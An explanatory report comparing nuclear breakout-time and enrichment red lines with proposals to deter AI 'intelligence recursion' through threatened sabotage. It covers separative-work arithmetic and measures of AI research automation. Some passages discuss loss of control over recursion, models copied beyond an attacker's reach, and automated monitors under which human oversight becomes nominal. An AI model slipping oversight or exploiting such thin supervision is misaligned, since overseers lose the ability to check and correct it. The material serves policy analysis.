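# Nuclear breakout time and enrichment red lines as precedents for deterring AI recursion

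## What is being compared: uranium enrichment, breakout time and intelligence recursion

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb once it decided to. American officials used it as their public measure of how close Iran was to a weapon during the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. Governments use such measures to set red lines, threatening openly or implicitly to respond with force or other harm if another state crosses them. Since 2025, several writers on AI policy have proposed a similar red line for AI. States would deter one another from handing AI research over entirely to AI systems, a step these writers call intelligence recursion, by threatening to sabotage any project that did so. Nobody has tried this policy on AI, and the closest precedent is the record of Israeli and American attacks on nuclear programmes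 that had not yet produced a weapon.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon gets its power from a chain reaction in fissile material, whose atoms split when slow neutrons strike them. Some fissile materials release enough new neutrons when they split to keep the reaction going. The two that matter for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which states obtain in different ways.

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier isotope (a form of the same element with a different number of neutrons) that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. Iran's plants did this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile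 Materials Basics* (2009) puts typical power reactor fuel at 3.5 to 5% uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium at 90% or more. By convention, uranium is highly enriched from 20% upwards, and a state with enough material and skill could make a weapon from uranium at any level in that range. An operator can reconfigure a reactor-fuel plant to produce weapons-grade uranium, so no one can tell from the machinery alone what it is for.

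Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 captures a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. The state must then remove the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons suit weapons programmes best.

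Whether a state pursues plutonium or enriched uranium largely determines what an adversary can look for and bomb. A reactor is one large building, and it holds no plutonium worth extracting until it has run for some time. A state enriching uranium can accumulate machines, skill and partly enriched material for years and describe it all as preparation for making civil fuel.

### Significant quantity, breakout time and weaponisation time

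How much material a bomb needs depends on its design, so inspectors use a standard amount called the significant quantity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, defines this as the approximate amount at which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency sets it at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of contained uranium-235. That much uranium-235 is found in about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, about 42 kg at 60%, or 125 kg at 20%. The significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture and is different from a critical mass, the least material that will sustain a chain reaction.

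Breakout time is the time needed to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. It depends on a state's enrichment capacity, how much uranium it holds and how far it has already enriched that uranium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the limits in the 2015 agreement kept Iran's breakout time at a year or more. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". By then Iran had exceeded the agreement's limits on centrifuges and held uranium enriched to as much as 60%.

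Once a state has enough material for a weapon, it still has to cast and machine uranium metal into a core and build the shell of explosives that compresses the core evenly enough for it to detonate. The time this takes is called weaponisation time. American intelligence estimated in 2015 that Iran would need a year, and a State Department official repeated the estimate in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months", without explaining his assumptions. The IAEA's planning figure for turning highly enriched uranium metal into finished components is far shorter, 7 to 10 days, because the IAEA assumes that the state has already built and tested every facility and has the non-nuclear parts ready. That preparation accounts for most of the year in the American estimate.

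Enriching the uranium and building the weapon can happen at the same time. The 2015 estimate assumed they would, which is why the agreement left Iran about one year from a weapon, not two. By 2025, breakout time had fallen to days, and most of the remaining time to a usable bomb was for building the weapon, which breakout time does not include.

The breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, which inspectors visit, although the US government had judged a covert route more likely. (Whether it still holds that view is unclear.) Officials knew about this gap. One told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that the breakout concept was a useful metric for quantifying American goals in the talks, a more modest claim than saying it measured the danger. For a government that intends to intervene, the important figure is warning time, the part of the breakout time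 that remains after it has detected the attempt.

A state may also come close to a bomb and stop there. Specialists call the capacity to build one nuclear latency, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats it as a spectrum. A country at the low end might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one at the high end has large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and missiles to carry the weapon. Iran was near the high end, but American intelligence agencies assessed in 2025 that it was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. By that assessment, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, they were attacking only its capacity to build a weapon.

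### Intelligence recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation, which then designs the one after. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt was chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The paper distinguishes recursion from AI-assisted research by people, which AI companies were already doing when it was written, and from the older idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a single AI edits itself.

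Their illustration starts with one AI system that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer runs 10,000 copies around the clock, which together do the work of a million human researchers. Their case rests on a much smaller overall speedup of tenfold, which would fit a decade of development into a year, and they do not claim that AI would advance a million times faster. If the cycles of improvement came quickly and did not level off, the result could be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion, leading to superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

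Two dangers follow, and they give governments opposing incentives. A state that kept control of the process might gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, an advantage so large that its rivals, even nuclear-armed ones, would be at its mercy. A state that lost control would endanger everyone, including itself. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards, because they think these safeguards are unreliable even for current systems and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. Their estimate rests on reasoning about how such a process would work and has no experimental support.

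Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on how AI systems that help to build smarter ones could make a temporary lead durable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. In the quoted remarks, both expect much faster research, but neither says that people would leave the process altogether, which the definition of a recursion requires.

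The definition also describes a way of working, not an amount of material as the nuclear one does. An inspector can weigh a significant quantity, but to identify recursion an observer would have to judge how much of the research people still do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The policy built on this definition is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a regime in which rivals answer any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of the technology or loses it, so other states have a motive to stop the project. Those states also have the means, because advanced AI depends on large datacentres above ground, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. A state that understands this will expect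 rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, and will hold back.

Their ladder of responses begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on datacentres or the power plants that supply them. The top rung is broader hostilities, which could include threats against assets unrelated to AI. They expect that strikes would probably be unnecessary because the lower rungs would be enough.

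Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default between the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone adopts it. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make the escalation ladder known to one another, build datacentres far from cities, and open their projects to enough inspection that nobody attacks a facility that only runs consumer services. They expect it to hold for some years, but not decades, while states work out forms of verification that would allow development to continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar regime, which it calls "Threat of Sabotage", and agrees that it may be the default, but adds that mutual restraint requires each side to see the other's projects well enough and to be able to sabotage them.

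### Which part of nuclear history

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI to nuclear weapons in several ways, which do not all support the same conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, recording where each chip is and controlling its export. They argue that both take an intricate industrial process to make, and that the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. The comparison is more useful for counting chips than for judging intentions, because the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to training a new model, while uranium enriched to 90% has few civil uses. They apply this comparison mainly to countering terrorists and small rogue states, and draw on the Cold War for the separate task of deterring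 a superpower from recursion.

MAIM is modeled on mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation, and its acronym plays on MAD. Critics have taken the parallel at face value, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls nuclear weapons "the motivating analogy for MAIM". Some have objected that sabotage lacks the features that made MAD work, such as reliable retaliation and certainty about who attacked.

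Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these objections apply the wrong standard. They say the parallel with MAD was "pedagogical". MAD works through retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a saboteur preemptively disables a project that it sees as an imminent threat. They liken this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not need to be identifiable, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible.

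If they are right, the relevant evidence comes from cases where one state attacked another's nuclear programme to keep it from getting a bomb, not from the Cold War balance. Hendrycks and Khoja mention only Iran, but the same reasoning applies to Iraq and Syria.

| Year | Target | Route to the bomb | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Iraq: the Osirak reactor near Baghdad | Plutonium | Israel |
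| 2007 | Syria: the undeclared reactor at Al Kibar | Plutonium | Israel |
| 2025 | Iran: enrichment plants and other nuclear sites | Enriched uranium | Israel and the United States |

The route in each row is the one the attacker feared; none of the three governments admitted to seeking a weapon at the time of the strikes. The last row also condenses a longer history. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model of covert sabotage, damaged Iranian nuclear facilities before the bombing. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran has declared but not let inspectors see. American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran resumed in February 2026.

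"Preemption" is a loose word for these cases. A pre-emptive strike usually means one that answers an attack believed to be imminent, while a preventive strike removes a more distant threat. By that standard the June 2025 strikes were preventive, if American intelligence was right that Iran was not building a weapon. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself uses the term "preventive sabotage" and cites an episode in the early 1960s when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The distinction affects how much warning a state needs and how it justifies itself. A government that strikes preventively acts on a forecast, and it may have to act while the other side can still truthfully say that it has done nothing yet.

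Other papers draw on the history of nuclear cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty in leaving the details of inspection to later arrangements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the arms control idea of response time to a mutual pause in AI development. Both are relevant to red lines because a red line is easier to monitor when the parties have agreed on limits and inspections.

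### What a red line needs

To work, a red line needs a threshold, a measure of how far the other side is from it, a declaration, a way to detect the approach, and an act that the other side believes will follow.

For uranium, the enrichment level and the significant quantity provided numerical thresholds, and breakout time measured the time left, with the gaps already described. Hendrycks and Khoja say that recursion gives MAIM its threshold. They write that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation on its own would clearly warrant disruption. They may be right about that extreme case, but a government would have to decide well before then, while people still did part of the work, and it would have no accepted unit for the time left. Hendrycks and Khoja also hold that a declared line can deter without being precise, and that continuing talks between governments can clarify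 a vague one.

Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, thinks the nuclear analogy is weakest on detection. When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe it. Rehman expects no equivalent of those filters for AI, and doubts that either side could tell when a rival's recursive loop had properly begun. But prevention requires earlier detection than in his example, because a test reveals a bomb that already exists. In Iran, inspectors provided much of that earlier knowledge at the sites Iran had declared.

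A threat has to be believable before anyone crosses the line, and critics of MAIM doubt that it would be. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state need not begin with its gravest threat. If other signals fail, they argue, limited sabotage low on the escalation ladder would show the rival that it had gone too far.

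## Choosing the threshold: enrichment levels and degrees of AI research automation

Uranium suits thresholds because its enrichment level is a physical property that a laboratory can measure. IAEA inspectors take gas samples from a plant's pipes and storage cylinders and wipe walls and equipment with cotton cloths to collect stray particles. Laboratories then measure the share of uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass. The result does not depend on the operator's honesty, and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

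People can accept a measurement and still disagree about what it means. In early 2023 inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7% at Fordow, an Iranian plant where Iran had declared production only up to 60%. Nobody disputed the figure, but Iran attributed it to unintended fluctuations in the process, and the IAEA later said it had no further questions for the time being.

### The ladder of enrichment levels

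Uranium enrichment from 0.7% to 90% is gradual, and operators can stop at any level. The few levels named in agreements and ultimatums matter because of reactor designs, IAEA rules and bargaining.

| Level | Technical meaning | Legal or political meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Ordinary fuel for power reactors | The highest level that the 2015 agreement allowed Iran |
| 5% | The usual upper limit for fuel in existing power reactors | The highest level that Iran accepted under an interim deal in 2013 |
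| 20% | Many research reactors run on fuel just below this level | The IAEA's boundary between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium |
| 60% | Very few civil uses | No legal status; the highest level at which Iran has declared production |
| 90% | Nuclear weapons, and the reactors of some submarines | Weapons-grade by convention |

The 20% boundary, which separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium, matters most legally. IAEA inspectors aim to detect the diversion of fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, compared with a year for low-enriched uranium. A boundary makes technical sense because a weapon needs more uranium as enrichment falls, until the device becomes too large to be practical. But a device made from 21% uranium would be hardly more practical than one made from 19%, so 20% works as the boundary because governments have agreed to use it.

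No enrichment level below 90% separates civilian from military intent, because a government can name a civil purpose for each one. Iran said it needed uranium enriched to just under 20% for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes, and it also gave medical isotopes as its reason for enriching to 60%. Few outside specialists found the second explanation convincing, but a weak civil explanation does not prove a military one. When Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, they argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme (Murphy, 2026, *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*), and enrichment to 60% was compatible with both assessments.

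Enrichment percentages are also a misleading measure of how close a state is to a bomb. *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* (Stephen N R) explains that going from 60% to 90% takes much less work than reaching 60% from natural uranium. A state that stops at 60% has therefore already done most of the enriching. It could also build a heavier device without going to 90%.

Even 90% enrichment is an ambiguous threshold. American and British submarines run on uranium enriched beyond that level, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection to fuel a naval reactor, once it has made arrangements with the IAEA. In November 2026 Mohammad Javad Larijani, a former senior judiciary official and adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said that Iran might go up to 90% for propulsion systems. This was not an official decision, but it shows that Iran would have a non-weapons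 explanation for enriching to that level too.

Governments can use an enrichment level to test another government's stated purpose. A government that says it is making fuel for ordinary power reactors has no reason to enrich uranium beyond 5%, and if it does, other governments learn that its account was at best incomplete.

### Loading the fuel at Osirak and Al Kibar

Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no known enrichment plant for Israel to watch. Israel feared the plutonium that their reactors would produce, and a reactor under construction has no rising percentage to measure. (The French fuel for Osirak was itself enriched to about 93%, as was common for research reactors of that type, so a strict line at 90% would have caught a civil fuel contract.)

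The threshold in both cases was the loading of fuel. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, but running a reactor fills the fuel with fission products, the intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, which a bomb would scatter. After the strike on Osirak, the Israeli government said that the reactor would have started up within months and that bombing it later would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. American intelligence officials said in 2008 that Syria's reactor, which stood close to the Euphrates, was nearly complete but not yet fueled when Israel destroyed it.

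Strictly speaking, the danger begins when the chain reaction starts, but loading served as the practical threshold because it is a distinct event and an operator can start a loaded reactor soon afterwards. Loading is a poor measure of how near a state is to a bomb, since Iraq would still have had to run the reactor, let the spent fuel cool and separate out the plutonium. It mattered because it would have increased the civilian deaths from an attack.

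This is a threshold of lost opportunity: the last point at which an attacker can act with consequences it will accept. It differs from a threshold of level, which concerns how highly a state has enriched its uranium, and from a threshold of stock, which concerns how much it has. These thresholds fail in different ways. A state can stay just under a threshold of level and keep accumulating uranium. For example, a red line only at 90% would have permitted the stockpile Iran had by June 2025. Murphy reports that it held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's yardstick if Iran enriched it further.

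A stockpile threshold depends on continuous accounting of the material. Inspectors have been unable to verify the location or condition of those 440.9 kg since the attacks, and in November 2026 Iran said that it would keep inspectors out of its damaged sites until the war ended for good. No one can rule out that Iran has used this gap in verification to move towards a bomb, although according to Stephen N R, no verified evidence shows that it has.

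A lost-opportunity threshold depends on the attacker's weapons as much as on the target's progress. In 2012 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by installing centrifuges under a mountain at Fordow, where Israeli bombs might not reach them. The United States had heavier bombs and could therefore wait longer to strike.

### The share of research that AI systems do

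Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold for AI will be hard to define. Their table of problems in AI policy separates tame technical tasks, such as preparing cyberattacks on datacentres, from "wicked" problems, which have no clear boundary or test of success. It lists defining escalation thresholds as a wicked problem.

The closest equivalent to an enrichment percentage is the share of a developer's research that AI systems carry out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has devised a scale of automation levels from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the upper levels. At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a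 problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this scale for an R&D Automation Index that it published in September 2026. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that it worked at AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no work at AL5 in any area it measured.

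The index is weak as a threshold because the company being measured produces it. Anthropic drew on its own records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. The nuclear equivalent would be Iran measuring its own enrichment level and announcing the figure without admitting an inspector. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks any leading developer could produce the same index from its own data and have third parties validate it. Validation would help readers compare companies, but a rival government would also have to trust the validator and would want it to have the same access to every country's developers. No body with the IAEA's standing does this for AI.

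Two readings taken six months apart do not show whether the share rose steadily or jumped when new models arrived. Either way, neither 26% nor 50% is a natural threshold. The share also depends on how the raters divide research into tasks, so Anthropic's 26% can be compared so far only with its own earlier figure, whereas 20% enrichment means the same thing in Iran and the Netherlands.

OpenAI has used a named capability as its milestone. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

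The figures behind this milestone changed gradually. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) ran for fewer hours in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge success and defined the intern in words, without a score that an outsider could check.

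The planned researcher would not necessarily count as recursion, because OpenAI says it will work under human supervision and recursion requires full autonomy. If OpenAI announced success in 2028, a rival government would still need to know what the supervisors did to tell whether the line had been crossed.

The number of agents at work is a poor threshold, although it is easier to measure than their autonomy and resembles a stock of nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated recursion with 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working without people. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This was not recursion, because those agents mostly worked with people or under them.

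### A doubling of the pace

Anthropic's safety policy includes a different kind of test, based on whether AI-assisted research has produced a sustained doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This test concerns the effect of automation and does not specify how much of the work people still do.

The nearest thing to an inspection on this point is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its measure was Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval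 1.5 to 2.8).

A threshold of 2.0 falls inside that interval, so the best independent measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. A mass spectrometer can easily distinguish 19% enrichment from 21%. The test also requires a judgement about causes. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If the rest had other causes, the central estimate implies that AI alone had not quite doubled the pace.

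Staff estimates are much higher. People at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express notes that this figure came from informal polls and interviews. A person can write code 12 times faster while the company advances only twice as fast, because other work slows it down. Self-reports are also weak evidence, as METR (2026) argued in May when it criticised the size and framing of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. It cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

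A foreign government that tested every model on the market would have missed the evidence of acceleration, because the models behind much of it were unreleased. Anthropic had trained several of them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi says that public models alone could support the view that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump, but that the internal models made this view untenable.

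METR's report would not have helped much either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his explanation that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The second concern applies less to uranium, because the IAEA can publish the level and size of a stock without teaching anyone how to enrich. It keeps centrifuge designs confidential, and nobody needs them to understand the published figures. In AI, much of the evidence that research has sped up consists of the methods that sped it up.

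The difficulty became clear in November 2026, when conflicting judgements about whether Anthropic had crossed its thresholds appeared within a week. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, reading the evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold it calls dramatic acceleration. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for doubling the pace, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold.

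Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other rests on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. According to the filing, Anthropic did not base its determination on what it had observed from current models. An acceleration takes months to show up in scores, so a developer that waits for proof will find out late, while one that relies on a forecast can announce a crossing before anyone could demonstrate it. An outsider asked to enforce this line would have to choose between the date of the forecast and the date of the proof.

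It is also doubtful that this is the right line for deterring recursion. METR found that people still controlled Anthropic's research and that much of the gain came from using AI as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. By its own determination, Anthropic would thus have crossed a red line set at a doubling while still doing AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from recursion. Their case rests on a tenfold speedup. The argument for an early line is that the danger may also come early. METR faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A government that shared this concern might accept a line that covered AI-assisted work, but it would then be threatening sabotage over something its own companies normally do.

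### Whether "fully autonomous" is a point or a range

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by recursion. Full autonomy is a fairly definite threshold for a single task, since a person either took part or didn't, but a whole research organisation approaches it gradually because some tasks will reach AL5 long before others.

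OpenAI's figures suggest that people are likely to remain longest in high-level planning. OpenAI sorts AI research into six phases proposed by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating the results. Agents took on more of every kind of work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they produced. People set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A developer could automate almost everything else and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main limits on progress. If so, removing the last few human decisions could change the pace of research far more than the preceding 20 or 30 points on an automation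 index.

Human supervision can also decline without disappearing. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Raj reports that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. These safety checks are in addition to any supervision researchers give their own agents, but they suggest how an organisation could have a person nominally oversee every project and seldom affect any of them. Its work would still be at AL4.

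AI research automation can have a threshold even though it is a matter of degree. Enrichment is also continuous, and governments made 20% a boundary by agreeing on it. They could agree that a particular step crosses the line, such as an AI system starting its successor's main training run without human approval. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes a similar approach for domestic policy. It would identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Developers that exceeded one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other uses, such as running existing models for customers. Thresholds for specific activities avoid having to define when research as a whole becomes autonomous. But a human approval rule would be easy to evade if one employee clicking a button counted as approval, and a foreign government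 could not check compliance by taking a sample, as inspectors can with uranium.

A threshold of lost opportunity needs no agreement with the other side, which was part of its appeal to Israel. In AI it might fall at the point where control of a recursion slips, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that there may then be no way back to a safer configuration. Nobody knows how to predict when that would happen. For a project that stayed under control, the opportunity might end when the developer copied its model to places an attacker could not reach. Loading the Osirak reactor meant moving fuel into a building where French technicians worked and which IAEA inspectors visited, whereas a developer can copy a trained model over a network without any visible change outside the building.

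## Estimating the time left: breakout arithmetic for uranium and for recursion

Once a government has chosen a threshold, it needs to estimate how long the other side would take to reach it. For uranium, the estimate starts from separative work, the effort needed to enrich a given amount of uranium from one level to another, which is measured in separative work units (SWU).

### Separative work

An enrichment plant divides one stream of uranium into two. Feed goes in, and the plant turns out a product richer in uranium-235 and a residue, the tails, that is poorer in it. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a course handout, sets out the bookkeeping. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so

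F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w.

The separative work is

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The value function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. S therefore measures how much the plant sorts the isotopes. In an ideal plant, S is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and so to the energy and equipment required.

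The worked figures that follow are arithmetic from these formulas, not published estimates. One significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, makes 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. If the plant starts from natural uranium (0.711%) and leaves tails of 0.3%, it needs 6,062 kg of feed and discards 6,035 kg. The work is

27.8 × 1.758 + 6,035 × 5.771 − 6,062 × 4.869 ≈ 5,400 SWU.

If the plant starts from uranium already at 60% and leaves tails of 20%, it needs 48.6 kg of feed and has 20.8 kg left over. The work is

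27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081 ≈ 62 SWU.

The second job takes little more than 1% of the work of the first because the machines have to handle the unwanted uranium-238 along with the uranium-235, and most of the uranium-238 leaves early. Natural uranium contains about 140 kg of uranium-238 for every kilogram of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment, 19 kg are left, and at 20% only 4 kg. The table shows the effect on one significant quantity, assuming tails of 0.3% throughout.

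| Enrichment level | Uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 3,516 kg | 0% |
| 3.67% | 681 kg | 59% |
| 5% | 500 kg | 67% |
| 20% | 125 kg | 89% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 97% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 100% |

A state that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done more than half the work of producing weapons-grade uranium, although the low enrichment percentage suggests it has barely begun.

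The same arithmetic explains the figure of ten weapons for Iran's stock in June 2025. The 440.9 kg of uranium, enriched to up to 60%, contained at most about 265 kg of uranium-235, and dividing by 25 gives 10.6. That count assumes all the uranium-235 ends up in the product. With tails of 20%, as in the example above, the stock would yield nine significant quantities and leave some partly enriched uranium for another round of enrichment.

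### From separative work to months

Breakout time is the enrichment work required divided by the plant's capacity. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated it for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (March 2015). He estimated that starting from natural uranium would take about 5,000 SWU of work. Iran was running about 9,000 first-generation centrifuges, which at 1 SWU a year each would have needed six to seven months. Using Iran's stock of 3.5% uranium as feed would have cut that to three months. If Iran had also switched on its 9,000 idle machines, the time would have fallen to between four and six weeks.

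Heinonen's 5,000 SWU is lower than the 5,400 above partly because a plant can choose how much uranium-235 to leave in its waste, the tails. A plant that leaves 0.4% instead of 0.3% needs only about 4,700 SWU, but it uses 8 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 6. A state in a hurry with plenty of natural uranium would accept using more of it.

Other estimates from the period were similar. In October 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put Iran's breakout time at 1.0 to 1.6 months, assuming Iran used all its uranium enriched to nearly 20%, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives two to three months for the same period. John Kerry, then Secretary of State, told senators it was about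 two months. Towards the end of 2015, Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* still put it at less than two months.

The 2015 agreement raised the official estimate of Iran's breakout time to about a year, and the US Director of National Intelligence gave a similar estimate in January 2019. By June 2020, a year after Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits, the Arms Control Association estimated three to six months. The Congressional Research Service reports that a State Department official estimated as little as one week in March 2022.

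After that the estimates stopped falling steadily. In September 2023 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated 12 days, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023), although Iran had kept accumulating material. USIP's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* cites experts who put the time at as little as 10 days at the end of 2024. The US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it had dropped from between 10 and 15 days to less than a week, according to Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb*. Iran had so much uranium enriched to 60% that little separative work remained, and the estimators were probably disagreeing about how long it would need to rearrange its centrifuges and get them running.

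### Why the estimates differ

In 2015, two careful analysts could read the same draft agreement and estimate Iran's breakout time at twelve months or at three. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas estimated three in the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*. He granted that the official assumptions led to a year. They were that Iran would use about 5,000 working centrifuges, start with no more than 300 kg of 3.5% uranium, and need the IAEA's full "significant quantity" for a bomb. He rejected all three, arguing that Iran could reconnect the roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges it would keep, that it could convert uranium enriched to nearly 20% from solid back into gas and start from there, and that a competent designer could build a bomb with less than the IAEA's amount.

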